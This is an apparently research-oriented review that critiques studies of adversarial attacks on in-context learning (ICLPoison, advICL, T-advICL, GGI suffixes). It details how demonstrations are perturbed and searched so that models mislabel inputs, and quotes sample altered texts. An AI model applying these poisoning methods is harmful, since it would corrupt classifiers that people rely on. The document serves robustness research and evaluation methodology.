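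### Suffix attacks from 2026

The word "suffix" has a different meaning in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026), where a suffix attack perturbs the last M examples in the prompt and leaves the earlier ones clean. Each example is a list of numbers, which the attacker may move by a distance of at most ρ. The paper studies a simplified model built on linear attention and defines its robustness by its squared error under the worst such change. GGI instead adds whole tokens to every demonstration, so results about one kind of suffix don't carry over directly to the other.

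*FlipJev* (2026) uses suffixes in the ordinary sense, but it places them at the end of the document to be judged, so it attacks the test input. It is relevant here because it includes the kind of test that GGI lacks. One fixed suffix flipped 46% of the decisions on documents that had not been used in the search. Replacing the label word in the suffix with its opposite cut this to 3%. No decision flipped when the label word was deleted, when it was used alone, or when the suffix's tokens were shuffled. A "boundary instruction", which should have weakened the suffix if it worked as a command, raised the rate to 59%. The effect therefore depended on particular words in a particular order, not on the presence of strange text or on the model obeying a request.

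Zhou and colleagues could run the same checks on their own suffixes by deleting "NULL", swapping it with "Remove", or replacing it with a random token. If the model still answered "positive" after all three changes, the particular tokens would matter less than their oddness, which would give the attention account some support. If the attack failed, the explanation would have to include what those tokens contribute.

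## Why does altered wording matter when the label is still correct?

He and colleagues found that small changes to the text of demonstrations lowered a model's accuracy far more than random labels did. With five clean demonstrations, Llama2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, labelled 88.6% of SST-2 reviews correctly. Giving every demonstration a random label lowered its accuracy to 82.1%. When the labels were correct but the texts were slightly altered, accuracy fell to 18.5% with synonyms, 20.4% with added suffixes and 26.8% with changed characters.

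SST-2 has two labels, so a label drawn at random is right half the time, and half of all 5-shot prompts contain at least three false labels. If the model relied mainly on how the texts and labels pair up, it would do badly on those prompts. Its accuracy hardly falls, so it must get something from the demonstrations that random labels don't change, such as what kind of text to expect and which words count as answers. He and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier experiments by Min and colleagues (2022).

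The contrast is weaker on other tasks. Outside SST-2, random labels usually lowered accuracy by more than 7 points, although He and colleagues write that the loss is smaller than that. Llama2-7B lost 8.3 points on Cola, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English, and 11.5 on Poem, which sorts lines of verse into three kinds of sentiment. It lost 16.2 points on AG's News, which has four topics, and 29.5 on Emo, a set of Twitter messages labelled with four emotions. The losses may be larger on these last two because a random label is right only a quarter of the time when there are four to draw from. Still, in all 30 combinations of six open models and five datasets, each of the three kinds of edit to the wording lowered accuracy more than random labels did.

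### The hypothesis that hidden states hold the task

He and colleagues start from the idea that the demonstrations first narrow down which task the prompt is about, and the model then applies that task to the test input. In symbols, with S for the demonstrations, x for the test input and θ for a possible task,

```
P(y | S, x) = ∫ P(y | θ, x) P(θ | S) dθ
```

(The 2024 preprint also multiplies by P(θ), which seems to count the prior probability of each task twice. The version published in 2025 omits the formula.) If θ is "decide whether a film review is favourable", the first factor gives the probability of an answer given that task, and the second gives how strongly the demonstrations point to that task. An edit that shifts the second factor would lead to wrong answers on many different inputs, even with every label correct.

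The next step is to locate θ inside the model. Llama2-7B has 32 layers, and each computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token. According to He and colleagues, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) found in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* that a model can answer correctly from the last prompt token's hidden state in certain intermediate layers, so that state serves as a compact record of the task. Todd and colleagues (2023) then extracted more concise versions of it in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*.

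He and colleagues tested whether damaging these vectors harms the model's answers. They ran Llama2-7B on SST-2 with five demonstrations, each written as a text, an arrow and a label. The prompt ends with an arrow after the test input, and the vectors are the hidden states at that arrow. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.3 or 1 times the natural spread of the vectors, either to every layer or only to the layer that best represents the task. Accuracy was sensitive to the noise, especially when it was added to every layer, and they concluded that an attack should disturb all the layers.

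This is weak support for the hypothesis. The model computes its next-token scores from the last token's vector in the final layer, so enough noise there would spoil the answer whatever the vector encodes. Adding noise to 32 layers also adds more noise in total than adding it to one. A better control would add equally strong noise to a prompt with no demonstrations, where the model has no examples from which to infer a task. If accuracy fell just as much, the experiment would provide no evidence specific to in-context learning. He and colleagues left the noise test out of the published version.

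### What ICLPoison maximises

ICLPoison edits one demonstration at a time. The attacker doesn't know the test input, so they use a dummy query, some other text from the same task. With the film reviews used earlier, the attacker's prompt is

```
a warm and very funny film with a cast to match . → Positive
the story never quite finds its feet . →
```

The first line is the demonstration under attack and the second is the dummy query. The attacker runs the model once and records the hidden state of the final arrow in every layer. They then edit the first review, run the model again, and measure how far each vector has moved. For layer l, with h_l(x) the vector from the original text and h_l(x′) the vector from the edited one, the distance is

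```
d_l = ‖ h_l(x) / ‖h_l(x)‖  −  h_l(x′) / ‖h_l(x′)‖ ‖
```

The double bars stand for a vector's length. Dividing by it scales every vector to length 1, so only a change of direction counts and layers with large numbers don't dominate. The distance is 0 when the direction is the same and 2 when it reverses. A distance of 0.2 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.98. The attacker looks for the edit whose smallest distance over all the layers is as large as possible:

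```
maximise over allowed x′   ( min over layers l of d_l )
```

The invented numbers below show the effect of taking the minimum. The attacker is choosing a replacement for "funny", and the example uses three layers instead of all 32.

| Replacement | Layer 1 | Layer 16 | Layer 32 | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| amusing | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| silly | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 | **0.08** |
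| hilarious | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

ICLPoison picks "silly", although "hilarious" moves the middle layer almost three times as far. If the task sits in certain intermediate layers, as Hendel and colleagues propose, "hilarious" would be the better choice. Real models probably have this problem too. The last token is always the same arrow, and the first layers have mixed in little information from the demonstration, so the smallest distance will often be in an early layer. The search may therefore focus on the layers that carry the least information about the task. He and colleagues don't report the distances that their edits reached, or which layer set the minimum.

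ICLPoison's objective also contains no label, real test input or measure of error. An edit scores well if it moves the model's internal vectors a long way in any direction, even one that leaves the answer unchanged. Any wrong answers result from this change in the model's internal state. advICL and GGI instead search for edits that change the answer.

### Searching for synonyms, characters and suffixes

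Each kind of edit is limited to five per text. To substitute synonyms, the attacker deletes each word in turn, measures how far the hidden states move, and selects the five words whose deletion moves them most. For each of those words, the attacker tries a list of near neighbours from GloVe, a set of word vectors, and keeps the one that moves the hidden states most. Character edits follow the same two steps with single characters, using letters, digits, punctuation marks or a space as replacements. To add a suffix, the attacker appends five random tokens and replaces each in turn with the vocabulary token that moves the hidden states most.

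He and colleagues give examples of altered demonstrations. Changing five characters turned "the worthy successor to a better tomorrow" into "t)eCworthy sucSessor to a bettnr toGorrow". A news item about the price of "crude oil" became one about "coarse oil", and the "United States" became the "West States". One example with an added suffix ends "dropped its fruit to the ground. Anti Africa OH Min==".

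The budget of five is large for short texts. An SST-2 review averages 14.8 tokens under Llama2-7B's tokenizer, so five changed words are at least a third of an average review. AG's News texts average 62.4 tokens, so five extra tokens make up about 7% of the lengthened text.

Some of these edits make the label wrong, although they are meant to keep it correct. GloVe places words close together when they occur in similar contexts, and opposites often do, so a "synonym" can reverse the sense of a review. He and colleagues describe no check on the meaning of the whole text. Cola labels sentences by whether they are acceptable English, so adding "Anti Africa OH Min==" or five wrong letters to an acceptable sentence makes its label false. The Cola results therefore mix the effects of altered wording and false labels, and SST-2 and AG's News are cleaner tests for character and suffix edits.

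On one SST-2 text with Llama2-7B, the full search took 571 seconds for suffixes, 343 for synonyms and 197 for characters. A suffix search over 1,000 reviews would take about six and a half days at that rate. He and colleagues attribute the differences to the size of each search space, but the timings don't quite fit that explanation. Trying all 32,000 tokens in five positions takes 160,000 runs of the model, while the character search needs only several hundred. Yet the suffix search took less than three times as long. Perhaps only the suffix search ran in large batches, or it tried just a sample of the vocabulary. The attacker has to search only once per text, before anyone uses the examples.

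### Results on open models

In the main experiments, He and colleagues altered all the examples available for prompts, drew five at random for each test input, and averaged the results over five runs. They crafted the edits on the same model they attacked. The table shows accuracy in percent for two of the six open models, including GPT-J-6B, which dates from 2021. "Guessing" is the score for picking one of the task's labels at random.

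| Model and dataset | Guessing | Clean | Random labels | Synonyms | Characters | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, SST-2 | 50 | 88.6 | 82.1 | 18.5 | 26.8 | 20.4 |
| Llama2-7B, Emo | 25 | 73.1 | 43.6 | 11.9 | 17.5 | 12.7 |
| Llama2-7B, AG's News | 25 | 73.2 | 57.0 | 13.6 | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| GPT-J-6B, SST-2 | 50 | 85.4 | 82.8 | 14.8 | 18.9 | 11.4 |
| GPT-J-6B, Emo | 25 | 58.7 | 46.2 | 11.7 | 13.8 | 9.6 |
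| GPT-J-6B, AG's News | 25 | 63.2 | 53.4 | 11.9 | 16.8 | 12.5 |

(For Llama2-7B on Emo with synonyms, this table gives 11.9, but other tables in the same paper give 14.9.) GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost far less when attacked with edits made on Llama2-7B.

Synonyms and suffixes usually did more harm than character changes. He and colleagues attribute this to larger shifts in the hidden states, but they don't report the distances, so their only published evidence for larger shifts is the lower accuracy. The simpler explanation is that a five-word change affects more text than a five-character change.

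Fewer edits also work. The next table gives Llama2-7B's accuracy on SST-2 as the number of edits in each demonstration rises from none to five:

| Edits per demonstration | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 88.6 | 70.1 | 52.9 | 39.1 | 26.4 | 18.5 |
| Characters | 88.6 | 73.5 | 57.2 | 46.8 | 32.7 | 26.8 |
| Suffix tokens | 88.6 | 69.3 | 50.8 | 34.9 | 25.1 | 20.4 |

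Changing one character in each of five reviews lowered Llama2-7B's score by 15 points, more than twice the drop from random labels. That is a remarkable effect for an attack that never sees the test input, but neither version of the paper includes the control it calls for, a test of random edits of the same size. If one random typo per review also lowered the score by 15 points, the search over hidden states would not be needed to explain the drop. If random typos lowered it by only one or two points, as one might expect of a model trained on text full of typing errors, the search would account for nearly all of the drop.

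### Accuracy below guessing

The attacked open models did worse than random guessing in all 90 results (six models, five datasets, three kinds of edit), which is the hardest part of the paper to explain.

advICL can also go far below 50% on two-label tasks, because its search uses each test input and its true label. ICLPoison has neither. Suppose its edits shift the model towards "Positive" on every review. The model then labels everything "Positive" and scores about 50%, because SST-2's two labels are about equally common. This is what happened with GGI. Now suppose the edits scramble the answers at random. The score is again about 50%. To get to 18.5% by choosing between two labels, the edits must push the answer towards "Negative" on good reviews and towards "Positive" on bad ones, and nothing in the objective favours that.

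If the model always chose one of the two labels, reversing each of its answers would give an accuracy of 81.5%. The attacked model would still be able to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, but it would give them the wrong labels. Word substitutions that reverse a review's meaning could in principle teach the model to do this, because the demonstrations would then show unfavourable reviews labelled "Positive". But random labels also put many mislabelled examples into the prompt and had little effect, and suffixes such as "Anti Africa OH Min==" don't reverse a review's meaning.

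The other possibility is that much of the output isn't a label. An attacked model might continue the prompt with another piece of text, a stray symbol or a word such as "good", and an exact comparison with the right label would count all of these as errors. Accuracy is then the share of outputs that are labels multiplied by the accuracy of those labels. If the model guesses at random whenever it gives a label, an accuracy of 18.5% on SST-2 means about 37% of its outputs are labels, and 13.6% on AG's News means about 54% are.

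This explanation requires a different scoring rule from the one described at the start, where the experimenter compares only the scores of the label words. He and colleagues write that they use "the default generation scheme for each LLM", which suggests that the model wrote freely and they compared its text with the correct label. They don't explain in either version of the paper how they matched the text to the label, what they did when the output wasn't a label, or how often that happened.

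The results suggest that the attacked models are producing outputs that aren't labels. Accuracy under attack ranges only from 9.6% to 26.8% across all models and datasets, and it depends little on the number of labels. With synonyms, for example, Llama2-7B scored 15.3% on Cola, which has two labels, and 13.6% on AG's News, which has four. A model choosing among labels should do much better with two than with four. In the table of edit budgets, accuracy also falls past 50% without levelling off, whereas a model that had lost the task and was guessing between two labels would stay near 50%.

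The third piece is a similar oddity in the results of Zhou and colleagues. They attacked LLaMA-13B on Rotten Tomatoes, another set of film reviews, using two demonstrations and suffixes that the Greedy search had chosen to produce the answer "positive". Accuracy on negative reviews fell to 11.3%, as intended. Accuracy on positive reviews also fell, from 94.2% to 55.9%, when it should have risen. If the model had answered only "positive" or "negative", it would have called negative reviews positive more often than positive ones. It seems more likely that many of its answers were neither word.

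Other evidence suggests that non-label outputs may not explain the drop in accuracy. The labels in the attacked prompts are intact, so the prompt still contains five arrows, each followed by a label word. Language models tend to continue such a pattern, and it is odd that changing one character per review should break it. A test in the published version that uses contextual calibration is even harder to reconcile with this explanation. This method, from Zhao and colleagues (2021), corrects a model's bias towards particular labels. In its usual form, the experimenter measures the probabilities of the label words for a meaningless input, divides the real probabilities by them, and picks the label with the highest result, so the prediction is always a label. With calibration, He and colleagues report 90.4% accuracy on clean SST-2 prompts and 19.2% under the synonym attack, almost the same as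 the 18.5% without it. If they applied the method in its usual form, non-label outputs can't explain the 19.2%, and the model must have been systematically choosing the wrong label.

Both explanations conflict with something, and the paper's text doesn't resolve the conflict. The evaluation may also be faulty. The released code should show how the authors scored the outputs, and the raw outputs from one attacked run would show whether the model wrote "Negative" or something else. Without those checks, the safest reading is that ICLPoison badly disrupts these models' answers in this set-up. An accuracy of 18.5% is not good evidence that the model confuses praise with criticism, and it isn't directly comparable with the accuracies that Wang and colleagues report for advICL, which come from a forced choice between labels.

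### Attention to odd tokens, and answers that were close to begin with

The hidden-state hypothesis has at least two alternatives. To explain GGI, Zhou and colleagues propose that strange tokens draw the model's attention away from the text that matters. Another explanation is that many predictions are already nearly tied between two labels, so almost any disturbance flips them. All three explanations could be partly true, but they predict different results.

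If the hidden-state hypothesis is right, edits that move the vectors further should do more damage, and edits chosen for that purpose should beat random ones of the same size. The published results don't test either prediction. They show that accuracy falls with every added edit, but the other two explanations predict that too. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why accuracy would fall below guessing. A model that has lost the task should do about as well as it does with no demonstrations, a figure that He and colleagues don't report. To separate cause from correlation, an experiment could take the clean prompt's hidden state at the final arrow and put it into the attacked prompt. If the right answers came back, the altered vectors were responsible for the errors. The result would depend on the layer, though, because the vector in the final layer carries the answer itself. Recovery would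 be more informative if the vector came from a middle layer and was recorded for a different query.

The oddness of the altered wording doesn't by itself explain the damage. If attention to odd tokens were the cause, the strangest edits should do the most damage. He et al. measured strangeness with perplexity scores, defined as the average negative log-probability of a text's tokens, so a higher score means a less expected text. On SST-2 with Llama2-7B, clean texts score 5.48, synonym edits 6.66, character edits 7.45 and suffixes 7.75. Synonym edits are the least strange of the three, yet accuracy is lowest with them (18.5%, against 26.8% for character edits and 20.4% for suffixes). However, an average over a whole text can hide one very odd word.

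Qiu and colleagues' sentiment-reversed demonstrations, described earlier, support the same conclusion. They misled Llama-2-7B even though their labels were correct and they contained no junk tokens. The model's accuracy also stopped falling near 50%, the level of guessing, as one would expect from a confused classifier.

If near-ties were the main cause, tasks with low clean accuracy should suffer most, because a low score suggests many narrow decisions. The advICL results fit this fairly well, since LLaMA-7B was both most accurate and most resistant to the attack on SST-2. ICLPoison's results fit it badly. Synonyms removed 79% of Llama2-7B's correct answers on SST-2, where clean accuracy was 88.6%, and 76% on Cola, where it was 63.8%. Random labels should also flip nearly tied predictions, but on SST-2 they lowered accuracy by only 6.5 points. Clean accuracy is a rough measure of the margin,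 though. A proper test would record the gap between the two labels' scores before the attack and check whether the predictions with the smallest gaps flip first.

Under the near-tie explanation, a small edit can flip only decisions with narrow margins, and further edits can flip decisions with wider ones. This would explain the steady decline in the table of edit budgets, at least down to about 50%. Below that, the explanation has the same difficulty as the hidden-state hypothesis.

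Two later theories concern demonstrations that harm a model in other ways. In *ICLShield*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) study backdoor attacks and propose that a model learns two things from the poisoned demonstrations, the intended task and the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, and that both influence its output. In the notation above, the demonstrations would support two values of θ. This could describe GGI, whose suffixes all serve the same target label. The theory would also fit the finding that extra clean demonstrations weaken the attack, since they add support for the intended task. It fits ICLPoison less well, because the attacker edits each text differently and picks no target label, so the model has no consistent second pattern to learn.

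Li, Zhang and colleagues show in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* that a model's prediction can go wrong even though nothing in the prompt is false. In their setting, the prompt contains correct question-and-answer pairs whose questions closely resemble the final one but have the opposite answer. They analyse this mathematically in simplified linear transformers, so the result doesn't transfer directly to Llama2-7B. But unlike the three explanations above, it offers a way for correct labels to produce systematic errors. For this to explain the effect of edited reviews, an edited review would have to end up close to the test input inside the model while carrying the opposite label. However, He and colleagues drew their demonstrations at random, so a typical SST-2 prompt holds about as many reviews with the test input's label as with the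 opposite one, and edits that increased resemblance in general would help the right answer as often as the wrong one.

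## Why do published success rates differ so much?

Two groups have run advICL on 7-billion-parameter Llama models with eight demonstrations, and their results are far apart. Wang and colleagues attacked LLaMA-7B in 2023. Simon Yu and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh attacked its successor, LLaMA-2-7B, in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (2024). The table gives clean accuracy, then attack accuracy, then the ASR in brackets, all in percent:

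| Dataset | LLaMA-7B (2023) | LLaMA-2-7B (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.2 → 40.2 (56) | 92.7 → 61.5 (34) |
| TREC | 58.4 → 5.4 (91) | 76.1 → 61.9 (19) |
| RTE | 61.8 → 0.0 (100) | 73.0 → 62.6 (14) |

The datasets' order of difficulty is also reversed. RTE was the easiest of the three to attack in 2023 and the hardest in 2024, so a search that was simply weaker on all three would not explain the gap.

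Yu and colleagues tested whether the way a system picks its demonstrations affects its robustness by running seven attacks on six datasets. Three attacks edit the test input, two swap the demonstrations' labels, one replaces half of the stored examples with unrelated news text, and one, advICL, edits the demonstrations' wording. With random demonstrations, advICL's attack success rate was 23% on film reviews (MR), 23% on product reviews (CR) and 32% on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another and may answer yes, no or maybe. The average over all six datasets was 24%.

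LLaMA-2-7B's answers depended on its demonstrations. Swapping labels, with a search for the most damaging swaps, gave an average attack success rate (ASR) of 89%. Of the seven attacks, the one on wording was much weaker than label swapping but stronger than replacing half of the stored examples with unrelated news text, which gave an average ASR of only 4%.

### Metric, chance and clean accuracy

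The two groups define the attack success rate (ASR) differently. Wang and colleagues measure the share of initially correct predictions that flip, while Yu and colleagues subtract the average accuracy under attack from the average clean accuracy and divide the result by the average clean accuracy. For advICL, the two definitions give nearly identical rates because the attack skips inputs that the model already gets wrong.

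Attack success rate (ASR) can be calculated by counting the correct answers that become wrong or by measuring the relative drop in accuracy. The two methods can give different results when an attacker uses one set of edits on many inputs, because some edits also turn wrong answers into right ones. For example, the accuracies reported for GGI's attack on OPT-6.7B, on 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, imply that the model lost about 464 of its 854 correct answers and gained 111 new ones. The first method gives an ASR of 54%, and the second gives 41%.

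Chance is too small a factor to explain the differences in published success rates. Every accuracy in the 2023 results is a multiple of 0.2%, as 500 predictions per figure would produce, perhaps from 100 test inputs with five draws of demonstrations. The sampling error would then be between two and five points. Yu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 5.2 points across three draws on SST-2.

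Low clean accuracy may contribute to the gap in ASR on TREC, but it can't be the main reason for the gap on RTE. LLaMA-7B's accuracy was closer to chance than LLaMA-2-7B's on both datasets, and a model that hesitates between answers is easier to push to a different one. But with a single demonstration on RTE, LLaMA-7B had a clean accuracy of 73.4%, almost the same as LLaMA-2-7B's 73.0% with eight. advICL's ASR was 78% on LLaMA-7B and 14% on LLaMA-2-7B, even though the 2023 attacker had fewer demonstrations to edit. The 2023 study has no TREC prompt accurate enough for the same comparison. On SST-2, the two models were equally accurate, and the ASRs still differ by 23 points.

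### The model, and a baseline that barely moved LLaMA-3.1-8B

Models of similar size can react very differently to the same kind of edit. Zhou and colleagues used TextAttack to misspell demonstrations as a baseline for GGI. The table averages their accuracies on positive and negative SST-2 reviews, with eight demonstrations:

| Model | Clean | Misspelled demonstrations | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
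| LLaMA-7B | 87.6 | 54.3 | 38% |
| LLaMA-13B | 92.9 | 92.6 | 0.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 88.6 | 87.4 | 1.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 89.2 | 84.7 | 5% |

LLaMA-7B, which produced the highest 2023 figures, is by far the most fragile of the four models. A difference between LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-2-7B could therefore plausibly explain the gap on SST-2. It is a less plausible explanation on RTE, where nearly all of GPT2-XL's and Vicuna-7B's correct answers also became wrong in 2023. For it to explain that gap, LLaMA-2-7B would have to be unlike all three models.

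The LLaMA-3.1-8B row suggests another explanation, the choice of measure. Zhou and colleagues wanted every review to be labelled "positive", and they judged attacks by how far accuracy on negative reviews fell. This measure ignores errors on positive reviews, which is where the misspellings caused errors. Accuracy fell from 97.4% to 83.6% on positive reviews and rose from 81.0% to 85.8% on negative ones. The fixed target therefore hides some of the effect, but not much, since the loss in accuracy over both kinds of review is only 5%. With four demonstrations it is about 10%.

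A bigger reason is probably that the misspellings were not made for each test input. An attack that targets one input at a time and skips those already misclassified can only lower accuracy, but under this baseline LLaMA-7B's accuracy on positive reviews rose from 82.7% to 99.8%. That rise is far too large to come from a different draw of demonstrations, so the same altered demonstrations must have been used for many inputs. The baseline shows that a fixed set of typos has little effect on LLaMA-3.1-8B, but not how well that model would resist advICL.

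The prompt's wording also differed between the 2023 and 2024 experiments. On SST-2, a more minimal template raised LLaMA-7B's ASR by about 30 points, more than the gap between the two studies. But the template that Yu and colleagues print for SST-2 has no instruction line. If leaving out the instruction had the same effect, it should have raised their ASR.

### A more restricted search

Yu and colleagues wrote that they mostly followed the original implementation, with a couple of changes. The attacker could alter at most 15% of the text. On RTE and MNLI, where each demonstration pairs a passage (the premise) with a statement about it (the hypothesis), the attacker could edit only the hypothesis. Neither group reports a limit on queries, and Yu and colleagues say only that most attacks took between one and two and a half hours.

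The 15% cap probably made little difference. Wang and colleagues don't report how many words their attacks changed, but they give an average BLEU score for 100 successful attacks on LLaMA-7B. BLEU measures how many runs of one, two, three and four words two texts share. If a share p of the words has changed, and the changed words are well apart, a run of n words survives with probability of about 1 − np, so

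```
BLEU ≈ [ (1 − p)(1 − 2p)(1 − 3p)(1 − 4p) ]^(1/4)
```

With eight demonstrations, the reported scores are 92.6% on SST-2, 95.8% on RTE and 97.6% on TREC, which correspond to changing about 3%, 1.7% and 1% of the words. The true shares are somewhat higher if the score also covers parts of the prompt that the attacker can't change, but they would still be well below 15%. Successful attacks in 2023 rarely needed edits beyond the cap.

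Restricting the attacker to the hypothesis limits the attack much more tightly. Yu and colleagues give an average length of 96 for an RTE example, and the hypotheses they print run from about four words to twenty. The attacker therefore can't edit most of the text, including any words in the premise that affect the answer. Editing the hypothesis can still be enough. In one attack they print, changing "5.5 million inhabitants" to "5.5 billion" in a statement about Slovenia flipped the model's answer to a question about a dispute over territorial waters. The edited statement is still false, so its label remains correct.

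This restriction is the best available explanation for the gap on RTE, and it fits the reversed order of the datasets. The evidence is mixed, though, because MNLI had the same restriction and one of the highest ASRs, 32%. The restriction also can't explain TREC, where the attacker could edit every question in full and the ASR still fell from 91% to 19%. That gap probably comes from some combination of the model, its higher clean accuracy and the template, but no published experiment separates their effects.

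Some of the 2024 figures also contain errors. The TREC test set has 500 questions, and each experiment with a retriever was a single run, so accuracy has to be a multiple of 0.2%. The reported attack accuracies for advICL with eight retrieved demonstrations are 56.3%, 57.41% and 59.42%, none of which is a multiple of 0.2%. Perhaps the attack ran on a different number of questions, or someone copied the figures wrongly. With 16 random demonstrations, RTE and TREC have the same attack accuracy and standard deviation, 59.21 ± 8.90, which is very unlikely for two unrelated datasets. For one retriever on SST-2, the main results give an ASR of 25.6%, but the accuracies in the appendix imply 15.6%. An individual figure could therefore be wrong by ten percentage points. The general finding that advICL was much weaker in this set-up is more reliable because it holds on all six datasets.

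No replication of either study seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026. In the 2026 experiments described earlier, Qiu and colleagues did not search for edits that flip a prediction, so their results can't serve as a third measurement of advICL.

### Random, retrieved and nearest-neighbour demonstrations

Yu and colleagues tested three retrievers. BM25 picks stored examples that share words with the test input, while SBERT and Instructor compare embeddings. They also tested kNN-ICL, a nearest-neighbour method. The table gives averages over the six datasets, plus the ASRs for two of them, all in percent with eight demonstrations:

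| Choice of demonstrations | Clean accuracy | Average ASR | ASR, SST-2 | ASR, RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 79.9 | 24.1 | 33.6 | 14.3 |
| BM25 | 81.4 | 27.7 | 25.6 | 18.8 |
| SBERT | 83.2 | 31.5 | 27.2 | 27.5 |
| Instructor | 82.6 | 31.3 | 28.2 | 28.1 |
| kNN-ICL | 80.0 | 77.2 | 79.1 | 96.1 |

Retrieval raised both clean accuracy and the average attack success rate (ASR). Yu and colleagues conclude that models rely too heavily on demonstrations that resemble the test input. The effect is modest, and on SST-2 the retrieved demonstrations were harder to attack than random ones. Part of the increase in ASR comes from the higher clean accuracy, which leaves more correct answers for an attack to change. With SBERT retrieval, accuracy under attack averaged 57.2%, compared with 60.7% for random demonstrations. That gap is 3.5 points, while the ASRs differ by more than seven.

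The attacker in this experiment presumably edits the demonstrations after the retriever has chosen them. Someone who tampers with a stored dataset has to edit the examples before retrieval, and the retriever may then no longer pick the misspelled ones. The attack success rates for retrieved demonstrations could therefore overstate how often such an attacker would succeed.

kNN-ICL runs stored training examples through the model and saves, for each, the model's probabilities for the next token together with the correct label. For a new input, it finds the saved examples with the most similar probabilities and combines their labels with the model's own prediction.

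Yu and colleagues suggest that altered demonstrations shift an input's position among the stored examples, and so change which labels it collects. A small example with invented numbers shows how this could flip an answer that the model itself gets right. Suppose the model's probabilities have a weight of 0.8 and the neighbours' labels 0.2, and the correct answer is "Negative":

| | Model, P(Negative) | Neighbours labelled Negative | Combined score for Negative |
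|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.55 | 3 of 4 | 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.59 |
| Attacked | 0.52 | 0 of 4 | 0.8 × 0.52 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.42 |

The model still favours "Negative" after the attack, but the combined answer is "Positive", so an attacker has two ways to succeed instead of one. The paper's kNN-ICL results also contain the most repeated values (SST-2 and MR both have an attack accuracy of 19.28% with eight demonstrations), so the average of 77% is better read as "much higher" than as a precise rate.

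### What a comparable ASR needs

An ASR means little without the clean accuracy, the accuracy of guessing, and the exact model and template. Most papers on these attacks give those. They less often report the following details, which matter just as much:

- **Whether the attacker made new edits for each test input.** advICL did, and the TextAttack baseline for GGI apparently didn't, although both misspell demonstrations.
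- **Which texts the attacker could edit, and how much.** This includes any cap on the number of words, the similarity limit, the query limit, and the rule for giving up.
- **How many edits and queries successful attacks used.** With these numbers, a reader could tell whether a stricter limit would have stopped them.
- **How many inputs each figure covers**, and whether the clean and attacked runs used the same ones.
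- **How the experimenter turned the model's output into a label.** Scores below guessing, like those of ICLPoison, are hard to interpret without this.
- **The result of random edits of the same size.**

If papers also released the prediction for every input before and after the attack, readers could count flips or compare average accuracies themselves, so a difference in metric would no longer prevent comparison.

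## Do altered demonstrations work on unseen inputs and in other prompts?

A developer building a review classifier might write eight demonstrations once and put them before every incoming review. An attacker who edits them can't know what later reviews will say. The basic form of advICL is therefore of little use to the attacker, because its search needs the review and the correct answer. The attack becomes practical only if one set of edits also misleads the model on unseen reviews. The edits must also work in the developer's real prompt, which may differ from the attacker's copy in its layout, instruction or selection of examples.

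### Reusing demonstrations made for one input

Wang and colleagues first tested what happens if an attacker runs advICL on one input and leaves the altered demonstrations in place for others. They took a number of altered demonstration sets, each made to flip one answer, and put every set in front of the same collection of other inputs. The average attack accuracy is the share of correct answers over all these pairings, and the average clean accuracy is the same share with the unaltered sets. Their transfer measure is

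```
transfer rate = (average clean accuracy − average attack accuracy) / average clean accuracy
```

The paper doesn't report how many sets and inputs it used, so the sampling error is unknown. With 20 sets and 100 inputs, for example, each average would cover 2,000 predictions.

On LLaMA-7B with eight demonstrations, accuracy on DBpedia fell from 78.6% to 52.7%, a transfer rate of 33%. The rate was 24% on SST-2, 9% on TREC and −2% on RTE. When advICL searched for edits separately for each RTE input, it reduced accuracy to zero, but on average those edits did not lower accuracy on other RTE inputs.

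A negative rate means that the model did better with the altered demonstrations than with the clean ones. On RTE, accuracy rose from 63.9% to 65.3%. This can happen because the rate covers all inputs, including those the model first got wrong. Out of 1,000 inputs, the edits might turn 80 right answers into wrong ones and 94 wrong answers into right ones, raising the number correct from 639 to 653. A negative rate shows that an attacker gains nothing overall. Wang and colleagues take it as a sign that the edits don't transfer at all and even improve the model's performance, but it can't show that the edits don't transfer, since the rate would be the same whether they had changed 14 answers or several hundred.

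These figures also partly make up for the missing test of random misspellings, because they measure the effect of edits that weren't aimed at the input being tested, though the edits weren't random. On SST-2, LLaMA-7B lost 22 points from edits aimed at a different input and 52 points when advICL targeted each input, so a good part of the damage on that dataset doesn't depend on knowing the input. On TREC the losses were 5 and 53 points, so nearly all the damage there came from fitting the edits to one question.

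### How T-advICL looks for edits that work on many inputs

T-advICL runs the advICL search on a small set of inputs in turn and keeps only the edits that help against the set as a whole:

1. Choose k inputs that the model labels correctly with the clean demonstrations. The attacker must know their labels. Wang and colleagues used 15.
2. Shuffle the k inputs, so that the search is less likely to get stuck.
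3. Take the first input and run the advICL search on it, starting from the current version of the demonstrations.
4. Put the result in front of all k inputs and measure the accuracy. If it is lower than before, the result becomes the current version. Otherwise, discard it.
5. Do the same with the next input until all k have had a turn. That is one round. Go back to step 2, for R rounds in all (three in the main experiments).

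The invented example below has four inputs, A to D, all correctly labelled at the start. The first round goes through them in the order C, A, B, D, and the second begins with A.

| Input attacked | Inputs now labelled wrongly | Accuracy on the four | Keep the edits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 75% | yes |
| A | A | 75% | no |
| B | B, C, D | 25% | yes |
| D | B, C, D | 25% | no |
| A (round 2) | A, B, C, D | 0% | yes |

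In the second row, the new edits make the model answer A wrongly but restore its correct answer to C, so the attacker is no better off. Without the test in step 4, the search could keep gaining one input and losing another indefinitely. The second attempt on A succeeds because it starts from different demonstrations.

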